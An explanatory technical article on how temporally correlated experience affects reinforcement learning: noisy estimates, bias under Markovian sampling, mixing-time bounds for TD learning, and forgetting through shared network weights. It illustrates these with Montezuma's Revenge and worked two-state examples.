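# Temporally Correlated Experience in Online Reinforcement Learning: Overfitting, Forgetting and Experience Replay

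## How an agent learns from a stream of experience

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A supervised learner is given a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas an RL agent produces its own data by repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting. The data therefore arrive as one long sequence in which each item resembles the one before. Researchers call this temporal correlation, meaning that samples close together in time are statistically dependent.

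Correlation matters because neural network training usually assumes independent samples. A network trained directly on the sequence often learns erratically, or gets better at what the agent is doing now and worse at what it did earlier. Many game-playing agents avoid this with a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (single steps of experience) from which they draw random training batches. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) gives three reasons for using one: the agent can learn from each transition many times, random draws break up the correlation, and the training data average over many past behaviours. These are different explanations of the same improvement, and distinguishing them requires careful definitions.

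### Rewards, values and the temporal-difference error

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player runs and climbs through a maze of rooms, collecting keys that open doors. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (here, the last few screen images), picks an action $a_t$ such as jumping, receives a reward $r_t$ (the change in score) and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. These four items make up a transition, and the sequence of transitions the agent produces is a trajectory. The agent picks actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

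The game runs at 60 frames a second. An agent that picks a new action every fourth frame, a common setting, takes 15 steps a second. If it needs 30 seconds to get out of the first room, its first 450 transitions all come from that room.

The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

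The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return, and one 300 steps ahead adds about 0.05. The value function $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$.

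The agent could learn these values by playing to the end of the game and recording the return, but a single return adds up many chance events and varies a great deal. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step instead. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the error that drives it, the TD error, and the update as

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\delta_t .$$

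The first two terms of the error are a new estimate of the current state's value, made one step later using one observed reward. The update moves the old estimate slightly towards the new one, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and taking the key gives a reward of 1. When the agent first takes the key, the TD error is 1, and the value of the state just before it rises to 0.1. On the next pass along the same path, the state one step earlier has a TD error of 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099, and its value rises to about 0.01. Value spreads backwards along the path in this way, one step per pass. The agent is using its own estimates as training targets, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn before the game ends, but a wrong estimate in one state becomes a wrong target for the state before it.

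Q-learning applies the same idea to action values:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b)\right).$$

The new estimate mixes the old one with a target, the part in the large brackets. The maximum is taken over every action $b$ available in the next state, using the current estimates, whatever the agent actually does next. With a table that holds one entry for every state and action, Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof does not require independent samples, so a table can in principle learn from a trajectory in its natural order, however long the agent stays in one room.

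A second family of methods adjusts the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $J$ for the expected return from the start of the game, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction of improvement:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the change in $\theta$ that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$. The formula weights that change by the action's value, $Q^\pi(s, a)$, then averages over the states that the policy visits ($\rho_\pi$, which discounts later visits) and the actions it takes there. In practice the TD error often replaces $Q^\pi$, since it is a one-sample estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. The TD error from a single transition can therefore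 be used to update both the value estimates and the policy.

### From a table to a neural network

A table needs an entry for each state, and an Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues called separate estimates for every state impractical, because nothing learned about one state carries over to another. They used a neural network instead. It takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and outputs one value per action. For a network with weights $w$ that estimates $V$, the TD update becomes

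$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t).$$

The table update changes one number, while the network update changes weights that all states share. Raising the estimate for a ladder in the first room therefore also shifts the estimates for ladders in the second. Researchers call this side effect interference. Interference is useful when it makes the other estimates more accurate and harmful when it makes them less accurate.

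The training method behind this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It minimises an average loss $F$ over a data set by following the gradient $g_k$ of a small random sample rather than of the whole set: $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, g_k$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states the two standard assumptions:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k \mid w_k] = \nabla F(w_k), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g_k - \nabla F(w_k)\rVert^2 \mid w_k\right] \le \sigma^2 .$$

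The sampled gradient must be correct on average, and its noise must be bounded. Random draws from one fixed data set satisfy the first condition automatically. Textbooks usually shorten these conditions to a requirement that samples be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn without regard to the others and all come from one fixed distribution. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), training error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or not at all, if the samples are not independent.

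Even with uncorrelated data, TD learning is not strictly gradient descent on any fixed loss, because its targets depend on the weights it is updating.

### How a trajectory departs from independent sampling

Two screens a fifteenth of a second apart differ by only a few pixels, so they produce nearly the same gradient. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026), a paper on the policy-gradient method PPO (proximal policy optimisation), describes gradients that point in almost the same direction update after update. A batch of 32 consecutive transitions covers about two seconds of play, so it is closer to one sample repeated than to 32 independent samples. In terms of the SGD conditions, the expected gradient while the agent is in the first room is the gradient for that room alone. The gradients average to the correct one for the whole game only over a run long enough to pass through every room many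 times.

Some agents avoid this correlation. Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) point out in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* that a video recommender can jump between unrelated states, whereas a robot obeys Newton's laws and has to pass through the states in between.

Narrow coverage is a separate problem. Shuffling the 450 transitions from the first room would remove the resemblance between neighbours, but it would not add any screens from the second. In a related experiment by Berrueta and colleagues, an agent had to steer a point across a plane to a goal, and one parameter set how easily the point could move sideways. With free movement, two strong algorithms solved the task: soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns values and a policy, and a planner with a learned model of the dynamics. As sideways movement became harder, both got worse and finally failed. The researchers' own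 method, which rewards the agent for spreading its path through many states, still succeeded at the hardest setting. They ran 100 evaluations for each of 10 random seeds in every condition.

They present the result as harm from temporal correlation, but it is better evidence about state coverage than about the order of samples. SAC already trains on random draws from a replay buffer, so the order of samples within its batches can hardly be the cause. It lacked experience of the states off to the side.

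The distribution of training data also shifts as the policy changes. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is to move left, so its training samples come mostly from the left-hand side. If the best action switches to moving right, the samples come mostly from the right. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that learns to leave the first room in five seconds instead of thirty collects a smaller share of its data there and a larger share in the second room. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) treats RL as a standard case of a shifting distribution, since the training data comes from whatever the current policy visits and so changes with every policy update. Freezing the policy would stop the shift, but neighbouring samples would remain just as similar and coverage would not improve.

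### Online, on-policy, off-policy and streaming

How much these departures affect training depends on how the algorithm uses its data. An online agent learns while it acts, whereas an offline agent learns from a fixed dataset collected beforehand. On-policy methods train only on data from the current policy, while off-policy methods can also use data from a different or older policy. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its target does not depend on the agent's actual next action. SARSA is on-policy because it replaces that maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

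Streaming learning is a narrower form of online learning in which the agent uses each transition for one update as it arrives and then discards it. TD learning, Q-learning and SARSA all started out this way (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024, *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*). An online agent can be on-policy or off-policy, and streaming or not. Q-learning in its original form is off-policy and streaming. Mnih and colleagues' DQN (deep Q-network) is off-policy but not streaming, because it keeps a replay buffer. PPO is on-policy and not streaming, because it gathers a block of transitions (2,048 in the comparison by Elsayed and colleagues), trains on it in batches and then discards it.

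Learning from old data can be unstable. Murphy describes a classic counterexample by Baird with seven states and no reward, so the correct value of every state is zero. A linear approximator can represent these values exactly, yet TD learning drives its weights to infinity when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. With on-policy data, TD learning with a linear approximator converges. Replay requires off-policy learning, so an agent that uses it to avoid correlated data loses that guarantee.

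### Overfitting, forgetting and loss of plasticity

"Overfitting" has at least three meanings in this literature, including overfitting to recent experience and overfitting to the buffer. An agent overfits to recent experience when it fits the current stretch of a trajectory so closely that its predictions elsewhere get worse. For example, after a long spell in the second room, its value estimates for the first are wrong. Checking its predictions on earlier situations tests for this. An agent overfits to the buffer when it fits stored transitions better than fresh ones from the same environment. This can happen even when both rooms are well represented in the buffer, and the test is to collect new transitions from those rooms and compare the errors on stored and new transitions.

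The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's performance in its training environments and in unseen ones of the same kind, such as a newly generated maze with the rooms arranged differently. Murphy separates generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments and regards both as important. Earlier work quoted by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead uses "generalization gap" for the difference between a pretrained network and a freshly initialised one.

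Forgetting is the loss of performance or accuracy on situations learned earlier, caused by later training. It often occurs with the first kind of overfitting, and it can happen within a single task. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) split *Montezuma's Revenge* into segments by score, with milestones such as collecting the first key and leaving the first room. They found that training on any one segment raised the TD errors in the others.

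Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn anything new after long training. The formal definition by Klein and colleagues compares two networks on the latest task $T$. One has been through all the earlier training, the other starts from random weights, and both get the same training on $T$:

$$\text{loss of plasticity} = c_T(w_{\text{old}}) - c_T(w_{\text{fresh}}),$$

where $c_T$ is the error on that task afterwards. A positive number means the history did harm. Forgetting calls for a different comparison, the error on an *early* task before and after the later training. The two can occur apart. An agent may lose its estimates for the first room and relearn them as fast as ever, or it may keep them intact and be unable to learn the third room. What causes plasticity to decline is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025), which also points out that some authors use "plasticity"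 for how well a network generalises to unseen data.

The two main harms that correlated experience can do are noisy estimates and overwritten learning. Estimates are noisy because 450 near-copies of the same few situations carry much less information than 450 independent samples, so value and policy updates are less reliable than they would be with independent samples. This affects a table as much as a network. Learning is overwritten when a long run of updates on one room moves a network's shared weights away from settings that worked in the others. A table doesn't have this problem because it has no shared weights.

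## Why correlated samples make estimates noisy

Learning from noisy data depends on averaging. A batch gradient averages over transitions, and a value estimate is a running average of targets. If $n$ samples are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so averaging a batch of 2,048 cuts the typical error of a single sample by a factor of about 45. Averaging consecutive samples from a trajectory cuts it by much less, because their errors tend to be in the same direction.

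### The variance of a correlated average

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be measurements at $n$ successive steps, for example one component of the gradient. Suppose each has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two that lie $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho_k$. The variance of their average adds up the covariance of every pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j).$$

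In $n$ of these terms a measurement meets itself, which contributes $\sigma^2$. There are $n-k$ pairs that lie $k$ steps apart, each pair appears twice, and each appearance contributes $\sigma^2\rho_k$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

*Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions*, a text on particle physics simulations, derives the formula this way, since those simulations also generate each sample from the previous one. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples whose average would have the same variance. For long runs, the factor $1-k/n$ has little effect, and the bracket becomes the integrated autocorrelation time, $1 + 2\sum_k \rho_k$. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) defines effective sample size with this long-run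 version, but the exact version is needed for a short batch.

Correlations along a trajectory are mostly positive, because neighbouring states look alike and lead to similar rewards. Negative correlations would make the bracketed term less than 1, and the average would then be more accurate than an average of the same number of independent samples.

A correlation of $0.99^k$ is a realistic case. Consider the returns from successive steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Each return is one reward plus 0.99 times the next return, so neighbours share nearly all their randomness. Even if every reward were an independent draw, the correlation between returns $k$ steps apart would be exactly $0.99^k$. At 15 steps a second, the formula gives:

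| Consecutive samples | Playing time | Bracket | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 seconds | 28.8 | 1.1 |
| 450 | 30 seconds | 155 | 2.9 |
| 2,048 | 2 minutes 17 seconds | 189 | 10.8 |
| 100,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes | 199 | 503 |

The 450 transitions from the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* therefore estimate an average about as accurately as three independent transitions would. With 2,048 correlated samples, the typical error of the average is 0.30σ, compared with 0.02σ for independent samples.

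Most of the samples add almost no information about the average. Twenty samples spaced 100 steps apart have an effective sample size of 9.7, compared with 10.8 for all 2,048, so discarding 99% of the data loses about a tenth of that information.

Estimating the effective sample size from real data is harder than computing it from a known correlation. According to *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulations and their Statistical Analysis*, the obvious estimate, which sums the measured correlations over all lags, has a variance that diverges. A problem specific to RL is that an agent that has never left the first room can measure only the correlations within that room, so its estimate leaves out the slow changes from room to room.

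### Policy-gradient batches and value estimates

A policy-gradient estimate averages the products $g_t = A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over a batch, where the advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average. The noise in this estimate depends on the correlation between these products, which can be weaker than the correlation between screens. Two neighbouring screens may be almost identical, but the agent samples a new action at each one, so the noise from action sampling is new each time.

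Suppose a tenth of the variance of $g_t$ comes from the state, with a correlation that decays as $0.99^k$ over $k$ steps, and the rest is independent at each step. The bracket for 2,048 samples then falls from 189 to about 20, and the block gives an estimate as precise as about 103 independent samples would, rather than 11. Advantage estimates that sum rewards over many steps restore some of the correlation, because neighbouring estimates share those rewards.

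*Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the noise in such a batch with the moving block bootstrap. A standard bootstrap redraws single observations at random and checks how much the average varies. This would treat correlated transitions as independent and make the batch look more reliable than it is. The moving block bootstrap redraws blocks of consecutive transitions, which keeps the correlation within each block.

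For value estimates, the learning rate decides how much averaging takes place. Take the simplest case, a single value $v$ that the agent moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new target. If the targets have correlation $\rho^k$, the long-run variance of $v$ is

$$\sigma^2\;\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\;\cdot\;\frac{1+\rho(1-\eta)}{1-\rho(1-\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and independent targets, the estimate's variance is 5% of a single target's. At $\rho = 0.99$ it is 91%, so the estimate follows the most recent play. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.001 reduces the variance to 9%, but the estimate takes about a thousand updates to respond to anything new.

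Correlated samples add less noise to TD learning than to averaging returns, because bootstrapping removes the shared future rewards from the targets. If the value function is exactly right, each TD error has mean zero given everything that came before, so successive TD errors are uncorrelated. If the approximator cannot represent the true values, some states keep an error of the same sign at every visit, and neighbouring states tend to have similar errors.

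Forzo, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise*, express this as a covariance matrix for TD noise, the vector version of the bracket above. With $C_m$ the covariance between update noise $m$ steps apart, the matrix is

$$\Gamma = C_0 + \sum_{m\ge 1}\left(C_m + C_m^\top\right).$$

With independent data, only $C_0$ would remain. The later terms also vanish at the solution if the value function is exact. This fits a 2020 result on tables by Li and colleagues. *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (Lee and Orabona, 2026) describes that result as showing that the main part of the error matches that of independent sampling, and that slow mixing adds only a temporary penalty. Correlation therefore harms tabular estimates mainly early on, before the agent has visited every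 state often enough.

### How constant-step learning settles in the wrong place

A long enough run would average out the noise if noise were the only problem, but correlation also causes harm that running longer does not fix.

A trajectory breaks SGD's first condition, that the sampled gradient be correct on average, because the next gradient depends on where the agent has just been:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(w, x_t) \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\right] \neq \nabla F(w).$$

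*Multiscale replay* (Nakul, Li and Pananjady, 2026) calls this difference the conditional bias. It matters because the weights also depend on the past. By the end of a long stay, the weights already fit the current room, so further samples from that room barely change them.

*Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise example of the effect. A model with one weight $w$ predicts a target as $w$ times an input. The input is 1/2 in state A and −1 in state B, and the target is 1/2 in both. The best weight is $w = 1$ for state A alone and $w = -1/2$ for state B alone. When both states are visited equally often, the best weight is −0.2, which is closer to B's value because B's larger input gives it four times as much influence on the fit.

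At each step the state switches with probability $\varepsilon$. Bresler and colleagues derive the long-run average weight under SGD with constant step size $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha/4 - \alpha\varepsilon/2 - \varepsilon}{\alpha/2 - \alpha\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon/2}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the samples are independent and the formula gives −0.2 for every step size. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the chain stays about 100 steps in each state, and the result depends on the step size:

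| Step size | Average weight, independent samples | Average weight, stays of about 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.098 |
| 0.01 | −0.2 | −0.126 |
| 0.001 | −0.2 | −0.191 |

With a step size of 0.1, the average weight has the wrong sign. The weight averages about 0.60 just after an update in A and −0.41 just after one in B. Each stay in a state is long enough to move the weight most of the way to the value that fits that state alone, so B's stronger pull affects the average less than it should.

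Averaging the weights over time does not remove the bias, because the table already shows long-run averages. Constant-step learning is correct on average in linear problems with independent data. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Allmeier and Gast, 2024) shows that, under smoothness conditions, the bias of the time average equals the step size times a constant, plus smaller terms.

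That regularity allows a correction called Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which runs the algorithm at step sizes $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$ and subtracts the second average from twice the first. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) proves that this reduces the bias. In the two-state example, step sizes of 0.001 and 0.002 give −0.1997 after the correction, which is almost exact. Step sizes of 0.05 and 0.1 give −0.05, because the remaining bias terms are no longer small.

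Shrinking the step size over time would eliminate the bias, but practitioners often use a constant one because large steps reduce the error quickly at the start.

### What no algorithm can recover

The two-state example shows that plain SGD can fail, but a better algorithm might do well on the same data. Bresler and colleagues distinguish failures of the algorithm from limits set by the data in least-squares regression, where a linear model predicts a target from $d$ input features. The inputs come from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The goal is a low squared error on a fresh sample from the chain's long-run distribution. Because there are no actions and no bootstrapping, any extra difficulty comes from the dependence between samples.

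The mixing time $\tau$ measures that dependence. It is the smallest number of steps after which the state's distribution is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The excess loss after $T$ samples has a start-up part, which comes from the distance between the initial weights and the best ones, and a noise part. The noise is the gap between the target and the best linear prediction. In the independent-noise setting, this gap is a fresh random draw with variance $\sigma^2$ at every step. In the setting the researchers call agnostic, it may depend on the state, as it does when a linear model cannot fit the truth. With $\kappa$ for the condition number, which is large when some feature direction is rare, the results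 are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Part of the loss | Independent samples | Best possible in the worst chain | Plain SGD in the worst chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $e^{-T/\kappa}$ | $e^{-T/(\kappa\tau)}$ | no better |
| Noise that depends on the state | $\sigma^2 d/T$ | $\tau\sigma^2 d/T$ | bias that never vanishes |
| Independent noise | $\sigma^2 d/T$ | $\sigma^2 d/T$ | $\alpha\tau\sigma^2 d/T$ |

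No algorithm can avoid the factor $\tau$ in the start-up part, because the data may not include a state that matters. The proof uses a chain with a common state and a rare one. If the chain leaves the common state with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.009, it spends a tenth of its time in the rare state, and the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart falls as $0.99^k$. About 12% of runs of 2,048 steps never reach the rare state, so they hold no information about the weight that matters there. With 2,048 independent draws, the chance of missing it would be about 1 in $10^{94}$.

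State-dependent noise adds another unavoidable loss, because the best weight then depends on how much time the chain spends in each state, which takes a long trajectory to estimate. Bresler and colleagues build chains that have slightly different switching probabilities, and therefore different best weights, but generate the same data with probability at least one half. The number of switches matters more than the number of samples. A symmetric two-state chain whose states $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.99^k$ switches about 10 times in 2,048 steps, close to the effective sample size of 11.

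When the noise is independent, the extra factor $\tau$ comes from using plain SGD. In the researchers' example, each state has its own weight, which doesn't change while the chain is in other states. The weight's last value depends mainly on a few recent noisy targets, but the averaging step counts it repeatedly until the chain returns. Their alternative, Parallel SGD, assigns the samples from a single trajectory in turn to $K$ separate learners and averages their weights. Each learner's samples are $K$ steps apart and therefore nearly independent. This removes the factor $\tau$ from the noise part of the error, but not from the start-up part.

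These are worst-case results, and a particular chain may allow better estimates. Bresler and colleagues found one on which SGD with replay does better than the general bound.

### Keeping one sample per mixing time

When noise depends on the state, a simple method called SGD with data drop (SGD-DD) is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It updates on every $K$-th sample and ignores the rest. If $K$ is sufficiently larger than the mixing time, the kept samples are almost independent, so the guarantees for independent data apply to $T/K$ of them and the constant bias disappears. In the worst case, the ignored samples add too little information to improve the rate, much as 20 spaced samples nearly matched 2,048 consecutive ones.

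"One sample per mixing time" simplifies the theorem, where $K$ is the mixing time multiplied by $L\log_2 T$ for some constant $L$. With $L = 5$, the leftover correlation adds an error of only about $1/T^2$. But for a million samples and a mixing time of 100, that means keeping one sample in 10,000, which leaves 100 updates. A smaller gap between kept samples may work in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

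The rule also requires the mixing time, which an agent rarely knows. Nakul and colleagues explain that guessing too large a gap between samples uses up the data after a few updates, while guessing too small a gap leaves the samples correlated. They designed their Multiscale Experience Replay algorithm to avoid having to choose a gap.

### Results for TD learning

TD updates are not gradient steps on a fixed loss. With linear features and on-policy data, however, the expected update points towards the solution, so the proofs mainly have to control noise and conditional bias.

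*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) bounds the error of TD on a single trajectory after a finite number of steps, whereas earlier theory mostly covered the limit of infinite data. The bounds are larger than those for independent data by roughly a factor of the mixing time. The proof covers only a modified algorithm that pulls the weights back whenever they grow beyond a fixed size. Without this modification, larger weights produce larger updates, which could amplify the noise.

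Lee and Orabona removed the modification. They use a step size that shrinks roughly as $1/(\tau\sqrt{t})$, prove that the weights then stay bounded with high probability, and average the weights over time. Up to logarithms, the error is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{T}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tau^2}{\omega T},$$

where $\omega$ is small when some combinations of features hardly vary. Both are upper bounds, so the square of the mixing time may be a cost of the proof rather than of TD. An earlier bound by Durmus and colleagues has only $\tau/T$, though its step size requires knowledge of the features' conditioning. Lee and Orabona's step size still depends on the mixing time. They offer a version that does without it, but its constants grow doubly exponentially in $\tau$.

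Some dependence on the mixing time is unavoidable for SGD-type methods, even in one dimension. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* (2026) proves that no general guarantee can shrink faster than $\tau/T$, using a noise term that keeps its sign for long stretches.

For a constant step size $\alpha$, Forzo and colleagues find that the squared error of linear TD falls quickly at first and then levels off at a value proportional to $\alpha$ times the correlation time. The squared error from conditional bias is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so noise causes most of the remaining error at small step sizes. Averaging the weights over time reduces the noise but leaves the bias. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound for Q-learning on one trajectory, with a mixing-time term that vanishes as the step size shrinks.

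### What linear theory leaves out

These theorems assume fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its features as it trains. Lee and Orabona mention an extension to the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are so wide that their weights barely move and they behave almost like linear models. The weights of deep RL networks move much further. An update can change which states have similar features, so a long stay in one room may alter both the features used for other rooms and the value estimates there.

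The theorems on TD and Q-learning also assume that the policy generating the data stays fixed. In practice, each policy update changes the data distribution and the mixing time. Zheng and colleagues study this case for policy gradients and find that a batch gradient is biased even without replay, because its samples come from a trajectory that earlier policies influenced. Their bound on the bias shrinks as the policy updates get smaller and as the environment mixes faster.

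That result assumes that every policy the agent might adopt mixes at a uniform exponential rate. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a policy that never picks up the key never reaches the rooms behind the locked doors. Its long-run distribution excludes those rooms, so even a perfect average over its data would give no information about them.

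## Why training on recent experience overwrites earlier learning

Correlated experience causes forgetting as well as noise. While training on the second room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a network can lose good value estimates for the first, even when every target in the second room is exactly right, because it uses the same weights for both rooms.

### How an update on one state changes another

Suppose the agent updates its value network on state $s$, where the TD error is $\delta$. The update adds $\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$ to the weights. If the step is small, the estimate for any other state $s'$ changes by the inner product of that weight change with its own gradient:

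$$V_{w'}(s') - V_w(s') \approx \eta\,\delta\,k(s,s'), \qquad k(s,s') = \nabla_w V_w(s)^\top\, \nabla_w V_w(s').$$

Researchers call $k$ the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter for both states and zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. When values are stored in a table, $k$ is zero for any two different states.

Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, use this formula to state what a network needs to learn without forgetting. A state's overlap with itself must not be zero, or the update could not correct the error there. The overlap between dissimilar states should be close to zero. They do not require zero overlap between all states, since that would also remove generalisation.

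Whether the overlap helps or harms depends on the errors. Let $\delta'$ be the TD error at $s'$. If the target there stays fixed, the update changes the squared error at $s'$ by

$$-2\eta\,\delta\,\delta'\,k(s,s') + \left(\eta\,\delta\,k(s,s')\right)^2 .$$

When $k$ is positive and both errors have the same sign, the first term is negative and a small update on $s$ also improves $s'$. When the signs differ, the update makes $s'$ worse. If the agent has already learned $s'$ perfectly, then $\delta' = 0$ and only the second term remains. That term is never negative, so the update can only make the estimate for $s'$ worse.

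One such shift is tiny at the learning rates that deep RL uses, but many of them can add up. Over $n$ updates, the total shift at $s'$ is roughly $\eta \sum_t \delta_t\, k(s_t, s')$. Along a trajectory, neighbouring screens have nearly the same gradient, so $k(s_t, s')$ hardly changes from step to step, and their TD errors usually have the same sign until the network has fitted them. The terms therefore keep the same sign for long stretches, and the sum grows in proportion to $n$. If the states came at random from the whole game and the terms were equally likely to be positive or negative, the sum would grow only like $\sqrt{n}$. After 450 updates, the total would be about 450 times a single shift in the first case and about 21 times in the second.

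Random draws from the whole game would also include $s'$ and similar states, and updates on those would undo part of the shift. Shuffling only the transitions from the second room would not undo it, because they would all still push the first room's estimates in much the same direction. Protecting against overwriting therefore requires training on old situations as well as randomizing the order.

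### A worked example with two states

Suppose a linear value function has two weights, both initially zero. State A has features (1, 0) and a target of 1. State B has features (0.6, 0.8) and a target of −1. The weights (1, −2) fit both targets exactly.

The agent first trains on A until the error is gone, which gives the weights (1, 0). Because the inner product of the two feature vectors is 0.6, this also raises the estimate for B to 0.6, so its error is −1.6. The agent then trains on B until that error is gone. By the formula, this changes the estimate for A by −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96, from 1 to 0.04. The agent has lost almost everything it learned about A, although nothing about A has changed and the network could represent both values.

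If the agent keeps alternating between long stays in A and long stays in B, the damage shrinks slowly:

| After this cycle of A, then B | Estimate for A (target 1) | Estimate for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −1 |

Fitting one state leaves the other with an error 0.6 times as large, so a full cycle, which fits both, multiplies the error by 0.6², or 0.36. States that look more alike take much longer to separate. With an inner product of 0.95, the first cycle would drive the estimate for A to −0.85, and each later cycle would remove only about a tenth of the remaining error. Reducing the error a hundredfold would take about 45 more cycles.

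Small interleaved steps avoid the collapse. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 updates in total, two orders of the same data give these results:

| Order of the updates | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on A, then 50 on B | 0.04 | −0.99 |
| A and B in turn | 0.87 | −0.88 |

Halfway through, training on A alone seems better. The estimate for A is 0.99 after 50 updates, compared with 0.64 in the interleaved run. Checking only the agent's current situation would show faster learning but not the loss.

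In Bresler and colleagues' two-state example from the previous section, a single weight could not fit both states. In this example a perfect solution exists, yet long stays still overwrite the earlier estimate. Repeated cycles eventually reach the solution, but only if the agent keeps returning to A.

### The same data in two orders

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at a much larger scale, using language models, in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. In this kind of RL, a model samples several answers to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and the update makes the better-than-average answers more probable. They saved the successful answers from such runs, then trained two copies of the starting model on them by supervised learning, one in the original order and one in random order. Each copy was trained on the data once.

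Their measure of forgetting takes the model's best success rate so far on each evaluation problem, subtracts its current rate and averages over problems. The results, in percentage points for forgetting and per cent for final success, were:

| Task and model | Forgetting, original order | Forgetting, shuffled | Final success, original order | Final success, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
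| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 66.1 | 64.8 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2-3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 53.2 | 57.0 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

Training on experience in its original temporal order produced more forgetting in all six settings. It also produced larger gains at each problem's best point. These gains outweighed the forgetting in two settings, but final success was lower in the other four.

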